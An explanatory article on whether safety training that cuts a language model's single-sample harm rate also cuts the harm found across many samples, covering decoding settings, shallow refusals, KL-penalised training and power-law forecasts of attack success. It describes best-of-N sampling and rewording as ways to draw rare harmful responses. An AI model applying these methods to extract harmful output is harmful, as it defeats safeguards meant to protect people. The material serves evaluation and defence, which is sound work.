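# Does safety training that lowers single-sample harm also lower the harm of the worst of many samples?

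## What is measured with one sample and with many

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train these models further to answer users well and to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. To check whether a model refuses, testers send it a list of harmful requests and count the harmful responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that such tests usually take one response to each request, or at most a few.

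A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a user who wants a harmful answer can ask repeatedly and keep the most harmful response. Safety training may make the first answer much safer without preventing a harmful one within a thousand tries.

### How a model produces a response

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to one. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

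Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gets the same response every time. The temperature, T, controls how random sampling is. The software divides the model's scores by T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, values near 0 approach greedy decoding, and high values push all tokens towards equal probability.

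Suppose a model's first token begins a refusal with probability 99% and a compliant answer with probability 1%. At temperature 1, one response in a hundred begins with compliance. The rate is about one in 9,800 at temperature 0.5, about one in eleven at temperature 2, and zero under greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude improbable tokens before sampling. A common method, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Here the refusal token reaches the threshold alone, so the compliant token is excluded. The same model can therefore be more or less harmful under different settings, so a harm rate means little unless the settings are reported with it.

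According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web interface, and the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the values in their chat products. Some developers no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature and both common cut-off rules as no longer supported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so an outside tester cannot request greedy decoding from that model. Where greedy decoding is available, some randomness may remain. According to Anthropic's *Method* page on the temperature setting, results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0.

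Safety research has relied on greedy decoding, which *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes as the dominant setup. It takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and seems to have little effect on results for a single answer. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, reports that six models had refusal rates at temperature 0, which is greedy decoding, close to those at 0.7. Greedy decoding is therefore a fair stand-in for one sample from those models, but it doesn't measure how harmful the worst of a thousand samples would be.

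### What safety training changes

A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, some of them harmful. Safety training is any later fine-tuning meant to make it refuse or avoid harmful output. In the simplest form, supervised training, the developer collects harmful requests with good refusals and adjusts the model to make those refusals more probable. In preference training, people or another model mark the better of two responses to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make that response more probable and the other less. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring system rewards or penalises them, and training makes the rewarded kinds more common. Developers often combine all three.

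Safety training, whatever the method, changes the model's parameters and therefore its next-token probabilities. It does not add a rule that blocks a forbidden answer after it is sampled; the filters that providers put around their models are a separate safeguard. It is therefore natural to describe the effect of safety training on a given request as a change in the probability of a harmful response.

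### The judge and the four measures

A judge decides which responses are harmful. It may be a person, a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the task, or a language model with written criteria. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, the decision of an ideal expert. The gap between them matters more with more samples, because each extra response is another chance for a false alarm.

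Some judges label a response as harmful or not, while others score it on a scale. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful requests with a scoring method, scores a refusal as 0 and any other response from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing it is. Angell and colleagues used a StrongREJECT judge with five possible scores and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. A different threshold would have given different rates of harm for the same responses.

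The harm probability p is the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt is harmful, with the judge and the decoding settings fixed. For a list of prompts, researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), a name they use even when the "attack" is only a plain request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ASR@1 for the expected share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response when the model answers each once, and ASR@N for the expected share that get at least one harmful response in N attempts.

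ASR@N counts the prompts that draw at least one harmful response in N samples, regardless of how many of the responses are harmful. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports two figures for the same 50 requests, an average over three runs and "pass@3", which is another name for ASR@3. A request that draws harm in one run of three adds a third of a success to the average and a full success to pass@3. A reader who compares one paper's average with another paper's pass@3 will therefore see a difference in safety that may not exist.

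When the judge gives grades, the worst-of-N score is the grade of the most harmful of N responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compute it in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by grading every response to a request and keeping the highest grade. This score can differ greatly from the average. In an invented example, 20% of a model's responses to a prompt score 0.5, one in a thousand scores 1, and the rest score 0. Further training lowers all the 0.5 scores to 0 but still leaves one response in a thousand scoring 1. The average score falls from 0.101 to 0.001, but the worst of 10,000 responses is still almost certain to score 1.

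### One prompt, many samples

For a single prompt the arithmetic is short. If one response is harmful with probability p, it is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, the chance that all N are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one harmful response is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful response each time it is sampled on a prompt, the chance of at least one harmful response is 9.5% with 100 samples, 63.2% with 1,000, and 99.995% with 10,000.

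If safety training cuts p tenfold, to 0.0001, the chance of harm becomes 0.01% for 1 sample, 1.0% for 100, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63.2% for 10,000. The training removes roughly nine tenths of the risk at 100 samples, but only about a third at 10,000. For small p, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. When that product is well below one, the chance of harm is close to the product and falls in proportion to p. When the product is well above one, the chance is near 100% and a moderate cut in p barely changes it.

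The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is constant. Fresh conversations with the same prompt and settings come close to meeting these assumptions. A search that adapts each attempt to the previous refusal does not, as Nguyen and colleagues point out about their own version of the formula. A provider that blocks a suspicious account also violates the assumptions.

### The same prompt again, or a new wording each time

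Papers on repeated sampling mix two procedures. In one, the tester sends the same prompt N times, so the responses differ only because tokens are drawn at random. This measures how much harm remains in the model's responses to one input. In the other, the tester varies the wording and takes one response to each version, which also tests whether the safety training holds across similar inputs.

The probability of a harmful response, p, can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none intended as a trick, and estimated p for every version. For one request to Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, p was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. A user who sent the original 100 times would have about a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful response.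 If the user instead picked one of the 25 paraphrases at random each time, the average p would be at least 0.19/25, or 0.0076, and the chance of a harmful response within 100 tries would be at least 53%. The formula still works for random rewording if p is replaced by its average over the wordings, and a single wording with a high p can account for most of that average.

A model with a low ASR@10,000 on fixed prompts can still have a high rate when prompts are reworded, even if no particular prompt is risky. Figures from the two procedures should therefore not be plotted on the same curve.

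### Three ways in which training could help

The question whether safety training "also" lowers many-sample harm has at least three readings:

- At a fixed number of samples, say 1,000, fewer prompts get a harmful response.
- Reaching the same rate takes more samples, so that a misuser who used to need 100 tries now needs 1,000.
- The curve of ASR@N against N levels off below 100%, and some prompts stay safe however often the user asks.

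For one prompt, any cut in p brings both of the first two readings, and the curve cannot level off below 100% unless p is exactly zero. Across a list of prompts, the readings can differ because ASR@N is an average over prompts that training may have affected unequally. Suppose every prompt has p = 0.01 before training. One kind of training cuts p tenfold for every prompt. Another cuts p to zero for half of the prompts and leaves it unchanged for the rest.

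| | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | about 100% |
| p cut tenfold on all prompts | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| p cut to zero on half the prompts | 0.5% | 31.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The tenfold cut scores better in tests with one sample or 100 samples, but worse with 1,000. At 10,000 samples it appears to have no benefit on the fixed-N reading, even though each harmful answer now takes ten times as many samples to find on average. Anyone who claims that training does or does not help against repeated sampling has to state N and which reading they used.

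Two properties of the curve matter most here: its level, or how high it starts, and its slope, or how fast it rises with N. In real data too, one curve can start lower than another but rise faster. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower ASR@1 had the higher ASR by 15 attempts. Among the models that Angell and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small N, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

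A curve can also seem to have reached a ceiling when it has not. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of prompts that drew a harmful response from the open-weight model Llama2-7B when the prompts were randomly varied. For the original model, the share reached 98.0% by 3,600 attempts and stayed there up to 7,200. With one form of added safety training it rose from 40.7% at 1,200 attempts to 58.0% at 7,200, and with another from 17.3% to 22.0%, with both curves nearly flat at the end. Both forms lowered the share substantially at every number of attempts tried, but the remaining prompts are not necessarily safe. A prompt that gives no harmful response in 7,200 independent attempts could still have a p as high as about 0.0004, by the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of attempts. Softmax also never gives a token zero probability, so unless the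 system cuts off improbable tokens, a true ceiling would require harm probabilities too small for a harmful response to appear in any feasible number of attempts.

### Who draws many samples

A persistent misuser may draw many samples to get one harmful answer. Feng and colleagues describe attackers who automate thousands of parallel attempts and need only one to succeed, and ASR@N and the worst-of-N score represent this situation. The attacker also has to recognise the worst answer, which is easy with an abusive message but harder with technical instructions, where a confident but useless response may look correct. Beyer and colleagues observe that a provider can notice and filter a stream of nearly identical prompts.

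A provider's model also produces a huge number of samples when many users each ask once, even though nobody selects among the outputs and no account looks suspicious. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That makes one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Ordinary tests are too small to detect risks this low. Beyer and colleagues report that test sets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. A clean result on 300 prompts, each answered once, rules out only an average rate above about 1%.

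Across a population of users, the expected number of harmful responses is the number of queries times their average harm probability, so training that halves the single-sample rate on those queries, at the settings in use, also halves the expected number of harmful responses. But the same training may only double the number of tries a misuser needs, and an automated script may be able to make the extra tries in minutes.

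## Why a model can refuse at temperature zero and comply when sampled

Repeating a request with an automated script greatly raises the chance of compliance if the model refuses only most of the time, but doesn't help if it always refuses. A test at temperature zero can't distinguish these cases, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, no matter how close in probability the others are.

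### What greedy decoding hides

Suppose the first token determines whether a model refuses a certain request, and every non-refusal is harmful. Model A refuses with probability 51% and model B with probability 99.99%. At temperature zero, both always refuse. At temperature 1, A gives a harmful response about half the time, while B gives one in about 10,000 tries, so a user needs about 6,900 tries for a 50% chance of getting a harmful response from B.

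A greedy test can therefore overstate or understate the effect of training. If training raises the probability of refusal from 49% to 51% on every prompt, the greedy harm rate drops from 100% to zero, while the sampled rate drops only from 51% to 49%. If further training raises the probability of refusal to 99.99%, the sampled rate falls 4,900-fold, to 0.01%, but the greedy rate stays at zero.

Greedy decoding can also comply when most samples refuse. Suppose a model opens with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" 20% of the time each, all leading to refusals, and with "Sure" 40% of the time, leading to compliance. It refuses in 60% of samples, but greedy decoding picks "Sure" because it is the most likely first token.

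When a model gives mostly one kind of answer to a request, greedy decoding and a single sample usually agree, which is probably why ordinary tests find similar refusal rates at different temperatures. With more samples, at least one is more likely to differ from the greedy response. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes prompts with a safe greedy response and several harmful sampled ones, and suggests that for some of these prompts the probability that a sample is harmful may be between 1% and 10%. The chance of at least one harmful response in 20 samples is 18% if that probability is 1%, and 88% if it is 10%.

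*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often the outcome changes when only the random seed changes. Four open-weight models answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures, and a language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 0, the range was 4.9% to 12.0%, although greedy decoding should give identical answers. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to rounding differences in the computation and to inconsistent labelling.

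For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the result over several samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Agreement at temperature 0 is high mostly because the model returns nearly the same text each time, so it is not evidence that less probable responses are safe.

Larsen's data also count against the idea that more randomness simply means more harm. The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at that setting, so fewer responses engaged with the request at all.

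### How much the sampling settings change

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so at any temperature above zero, only a cutoff rule such as top-k or top-p can exclude a harmful response. How often the model produces one depends on the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in that response.

Suppose a model begins its response to a request with a refusal with probability 0.97 and with a compliant answer with probability 0.03. Half of the compliant answers are harmful, and the rest are vague, wrong or innocuous. The probability p of a harmful response is then 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. Greedy decoding always refuses, but 100 samples at temperature 1 contain at least one harmful response with probability 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%.

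A temperature of 0.5 squares the two first-token probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the chance of a compliant opening from 3% to about 0.1%. If the later token distributions stay the same, the chance p that a single response is harmful is about 0.0005, and 100 samples contain a harmful response only about 5% of the time. Drawing about 3,200 samples brings that chance back to 78%. In practice, the lower temperature would also sharpen the later token distributions. This could raise or lower the share of compliant responses that are harmful, which was half, depending on whether the most probable compliant answer is harmful.

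Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, fits harm rates with a similar formula, p = exp(−α − η/T). Raising the temperature T reduces the effect of the barrier η but not of the barrier α. In the example above, η is about 3.5, the logarithm of 0.97/0.03, and α is about 0.7, the logarithm of 2. With these values, the formula closely matches the example at low temperatures, where compliance is rare. Biroli reports that values fitted at one temperature predicted the many-sample harm rate at others. The physical picture behind the formula is an assumption. The experiments also varied the prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of temperature on a fixed input.

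Cut-off rules such as top-p can remove the compliant opening altogether. Another common rule, top-k, keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their combined probability, so k = 1 is greedy decoding and k = 2 keeps both openings here. Both rules then rescale the surviving probabilities to add up to one. The results for the same request are as follows, with the continuation unchanged and the temperature applied before the cut-off:

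| Settings | Chance of a compliant opening | p | At least one harmful response in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 5% |
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 3% | 0.015 | 78% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.98 | 3% | 0.015 | 78% |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.95 | 15% | 0.075 | over 99.9% |

A small change in the top-p threshold can take this request from never getting an unsafe response to getting at least one in most batches of 100. The threshold that blocks compliance at temperature 1 also fails at temperature 2, because the refusal token's probability falls to 85% and no longer reaches the threshold alone. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists high temperature and a large top-p among the settings that make rare unsafe responses easier to find.

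In real models, the choice is rarely between just two tokens. If the 3% were spread over 30 compliant openings of 0.1% each, a top-p of 0.98 would keep ten of them, and p would fall from 0.015 to about 0.005. Some openings, such as "This" or "To", can also begin either a refusal or a harmful answer. The response then becomes one or the other at a later token, where the harmful option may be probable enough to survive the cut-off. A cut-off makes p exactly zero only if every harmful response contains at least one token that the rule excludes.

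### Refusal in the first few tokens

In the worked example, the opening decides whether the model refuses, and research suggests this was nearly true of older models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

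The researchers then made the original models, which had no safety training, begin their responses with the same kinds of words. Without a required opening, the original Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 16.4% when it had to begin with "I cannot" and to 2.1% when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening cut the original Gemma model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal tends to continue as a refusal, so safety training could produce most of its visible effect by making a refusal opening more likely.

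Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and original models along the text of harmful answers. The models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Safety training did little to stop a response that had already started harmfully. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model went on to give a harmful response in 42.1% of cases. When given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0% of cases.

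For most harmful responses, p is roughly the chance of a non-refusing opening multiplied by the chance of harm after such an opening. If training has lowered only the chance of the opening, repeated sampling can produce a harmful response by drawing that unlikely opening once.

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for each kind of training. In supervised training, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, the training has little chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

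They tested a remedy on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built 256 safety examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful response and a refusal. In half of the training draws the model learned to refuse from the start, and in the other half it learned to refuse after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful response. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The table gives the share of requests that drew harmful responses before and after this extra training:

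| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests. The 54.9% is striking because the same model gave no harmful responses to HEx-PHI in the ordinary test. But the test of changed settings varied the temperature and cut-off rules and also used repeated sampling, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the settings and how much from the extra tries. Usefulness fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers.

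In the worked example, a deeper refusal of this kind might lower the harmful share of compliant continuations from 50% to 5%. The model would open with compliance just as often, but p would fall to 0.0015 and the chance of harm in 100 samples would fall from 78% to 14%. A greedy test would not detect this improvement, because greedy decoding would give the same refusal as before.

Later work supports this finding but qualifies it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why the effect is concentrated on early tokens. The original model already continues a refusal consistently, so the later tokens of a training refusal are easy to predict and change the model's parameters little. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the order of the training examples matters. Its staged ordering suppressed unsafe tokens about three times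 as much in total as standard preference training, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100. Standard training also had some effect at those later positions, so its effect is mostly, but not entirely, "a few tokens deep."

The models may also have more information about safety than their next tokens show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal state of models partway through harmful responses. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless text, and it did so better the further the response had gone. A model whose refusal is shallow can therefore still represent harm, even if this doesn't change what it writes next.

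Another approach, described in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, uses a detector to flag prompts and starts the response to each flagged prompt with one or two fixed refusal tokens. Temperature and cut-off rules then don't affect the opening. The protection depends on the detector recognising the prompt, and an imposed opening doesn't always prevent a harmful continuation. In a model without safety training, Qi and colleagues still measured 16.4% harmful responses after "I cannot".

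### What the training objective leaves behind

Better training might fix shallow refusal. More generally, though, a common training objective leaves some probability on harmful responses even if training works perfectly.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. If the developer maximised this score alone, the language model could collapse onto a few high-scoring responses, including some that exploit errors in the reward model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses y drawn from the new model. Here π₀(y) is the original probability of a response and π(y) the new one. For a given prompt, with r(y) as the reward,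 the objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to one. The number β sets the price of moving away from the original model. A large β keeps the new model close to it, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

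r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

The terms that are the same for every response go into a constant, Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior belief, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to earlier work on control. The same form underlies *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a popular method that trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

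Now compare a harmful response with a harmless one whose reward is higher by Δ. Dividing one solution by the other removes Z. Training has multiplied the odds of the harmful response against the harmless one by

exp(−Δ/β)

This factor shrinks quickly as the reward gap grows, but it is never zero. As π(y) approaches zero, the logarithm in the derivative falls without limit, so restoring a tiny amount of probability to that response lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states more generally that if the original model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum.

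Suppose that harmful and harmless responses start out equally likely, all harmless responses earn the same reward and all harmful ones earn Δ less. With Δ/β = 5 the odds of harm fall about 148-fold, to p = 0.0067, and roughly 100 samples restore an even chance of at least one harmful response. Other values give very different results:

| Δ/β | p after training | Samples for an even chance of harm |
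|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | about 5 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | about 100 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 15,000 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | about 340 million |

Each unit added to Δ/β multiplies the number of samples needed to get a harmful response by about 2.7. A moderate increase in the reward gap can therefore raise that number far above what a casual user could draw, and a larger increase can raise it above what an automated script could draw.

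The calculation assumes that the reward model penalises every harmful response. If it wrongly gives 1% of them the same reward as a refusal, the odds with Δ/β = 5 fall only about 60-fold. Increasing Δ/β then cannot reduce the odds more than 100-fold, because training does not change how probable the unpenalised 1% are relative to a refusal. After strong training, these responses would make up most of the remaining harm. Under repeated sampling, a small share of unpenalised harmful responses can therefore matter more than the size of the penalty on the rest.

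*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concludes from research on reinforcement learning that safety training makes harmful output less probable but does not remove the capability to produce it. The formula is consistent with the claim about probability, but it doesn't establish anything about capability in general because it describes only how one objective redistributes probability among responses.

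Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the responses with the highest reward, so any harmful response with a lower reward gets zero. They also describe a yes-or-no target that gives forbidden responses zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A language model with finite softmax scores can only approach either target. A filter outside the model can enforce the yes-or-no rule by discarding forbidden responses, but only those it recognises.

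Actual training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) observes that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability only of responses it samples, which makes very rare ones hard to suppress. The formula is therefore a poor guide to a finished model's exact harm probability.

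### When a non-zero probability is negligible

A developer could accept all of this and still deny that repeated sampling is a practical problem, because a nonzero harm probability can be as small as 10^-12. At that probability, a misuser who sends the request 10,000 times has a one-in-100-million chance of getting a harmful response. Even if users sent the request a billion times a day, the provider could expect one harmful response in about 1,000 days. In the formula, starting odds of 1 to 1 and a Δ/β of 27.6 are enough to make the probability this low.

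Softmax and the KL penalty explain why a model that refuses at temperature zero can still comply when sampled, but they don't determine how often it will. The probability of harm could be one in a hundred, which would undermine a safety claim within minutes, or one in a trillion, which would hardly matter. Only measurement can settle which it is, and that does not always take a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

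## How differences between prompts shape the many-sample rate

Each prompt in a safety test has its own probability of producing a harmful response. After safety training, a model may answer one request harmfully in one sample out of ten and another in one out of a million. ASR@1 depends only on the average of these probabilities, but ASR@N also depends on how much they vary between prompts, so two models with the same ASR@1 can have very different rates after 1,000 samples.

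### From one prompt to a list

If a prompt has harm probability p, all N samples are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the list gives the expected share of prompts that have drawn no harmful response after N samples. Call that share the gap, because it is the distance between ASR@N and 100%. With E for the average over prompts,

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

For N = 1 the right-hand side is E[p], the average harm probability.

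This formula guarantees that if training doesn't raise p for any prompt, ASR@N cannot rise for any N. This is because (1 − p)^N falls only when p rises.

Lowering the average p across prompts does not guarantee a lower many-sample rate. Suppose a model responds harmfully half the time to 10 prompts out of 100 and never to the other 90. Its ASR@1 is 5% and its ASR@1,000 is 10%. If training then changes p to 0.005 for every prompt, ASR@1 falls to 0.5%, but ASR@1,000 rises to 99.3% because the model now has a small chance of responding harmfully to the 90 prompts that were previously safe.

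ASR@1 alone therefore leaves ASR@N almost undetermined. If ASR@1 is m, ASR@N can lie anywhere from m to 1 − (1 − m)^N. With an ASR@1 of 0.5%, for example, ASR@1,000 can be anything from 0.5% to 99.3%. ASR@N equals m when a share m of the prompts always get a harmful response and the rest never do, and it reaches the upper limit when every prompt has p = m. Any difference in p between prompts puts ASR@N below that limit, because (1 − p)^N is convex in p and its average over unequal values of p is therefore larger than its value at their average.

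### Two kinds of training with the same single-sample rate

Suppose all 100 prompts on a list start at p = 0.05. Training A cuts p to 0.005 on every prompt. Training B leaves p unchanged on 10 prompts and cuts it to practically zero on the other 90. Neither raises p on any prompt, and both end with an ASR@1 of 0.5%.

| | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | about 100% |
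| Training A | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| Training B | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% |

Testing with one sample per prompt cannot distinguish A from B, and testing with ten barely can. With 1,000 samples per prompt, nearly every prompt produces at least one harmful response under A, compared with only one in ten under B.

Training A raises the number of samples a user needs for an even chance of a harmful response to any given prompt from 14 to 139, which is still few for an automated script. Under B, the same script gets no harmful responses to 90 of the 100 prompts, but the other 10 still take only 14 samples each for an even chance.

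Whether a probability is "practically zero" also depends on the number of samples. If the 90 prompts have p = 0.000001 under B, they add less than a tenth of a percentage point to ASR@1,000 and about one point to ASR@10,000, but ASR@1,000,000 would be about 67%.

Which training is better depends on how many times users try each prompt. If many users send each prompt once, both models give a harmful response to one query in 200. A misuser who keeps trying can eventually get an answer to any request under A, but to only ten requests under B. A developer might still prefer A if those ten are the most dangerous, which ASR@N does not reflect because it counts every prompt equally.

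Sampling each prompt repeatedly does distinguish training A from training B. With 100 samples per prompt, a tester would find about 50 harmful responses among 10,000 under either training. Under A they would fall on about 39 different prompts, and under B on the same ten. Forecasts of the many-sample rate rely on such counts of harmful responses for each prompt.

### Where a power law comes from

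For a single prompt with a small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so the gap shrinks exponentially. At p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 samples and 0.004% after 1,000. Over a list of prompts, researchers have often found a much slower decline that follows a power law, aN^(−b). Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the gap by 10^(−b), which is about a third if b is 0.5.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how exponential curves for single prompts could average to a power law. They reanalysed data from two earlier papers, each co-written by some of them. In one, the small open-weight Pythia models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, commercial and open-weight chat models were repeatedly attacked with 159 harmful prompts. In both datasets, the curve for each problem or prompt was exponential,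 as it must be mathematically, but the average followed a power law for most models.

The gap between the many-sample rate and 100% comes mainly from prompts with a very small p, the chance that a single sample is harmful. After N samples, most prompts with p well above 1/N have produced a harmful response and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the gap is roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/N, the gap shrinks in the same way.

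The calculation is short. Suppose that near zero the density of p across prompts is C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. For large N only small values of p matter, so

gap ≈ ∫ e^(−pN) · C·p^(b−1) dp

Substituting u = pN takes N outside the integral:

gap ≈ C·N^(−b) · ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a constant here. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p near zero has this form.

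A small b means that many prompts have a p close to zero, so the gap closes slowly. If p is uniform between zero and some maximum, b is 1, and taking ten times as many samples cuts the gap tenfold. If no prompt has a p below some positive minimum, the gap doesn't follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain an exception in the attack data, where the rate for Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt had produced a harmful response within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the rise in the average.

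They suggest that power laws may be common partly because people who build test sets choose problems of widely varying difficulty, and partly because researchers take more interest in regular patterns. The exponent b therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, so comparing slopes before and after safety training means little unless both tests use the same prompts.

### Forecasting 1,000 samples from 100

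Feng and colleagues turn this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across prompts, with a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Depending on α and β, the distribution can concentrate near zero, near one, at both ends or in the middle.

Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N, so the average has an exact form:

gap = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

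For large N, the last factor approaches N^(−α), so the gap falls as a power law with exponent α. β affects only the constant in front.

The fitted parameters explain why the ranking of two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of attempts grew. The first method had α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, and the second had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The average p, α/(α+β), is about 27% for the first method and 15% for the second. But the gap to 100% closes much faster with the larger α, and after 1,000 attempts the measured rates were 75.2% for the first method and 92.6% for the second.

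To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues take n samples for each prompt, count the harmful ones, and find the α and β that make those counts most probable. Their most accurate version then multiplies the gap measured at n samples by (n/N)^α to forecast the gap at N samples. With α = 0.37, a gap of 25% after 100 samples gives a forecast of about 11% after 1,000.

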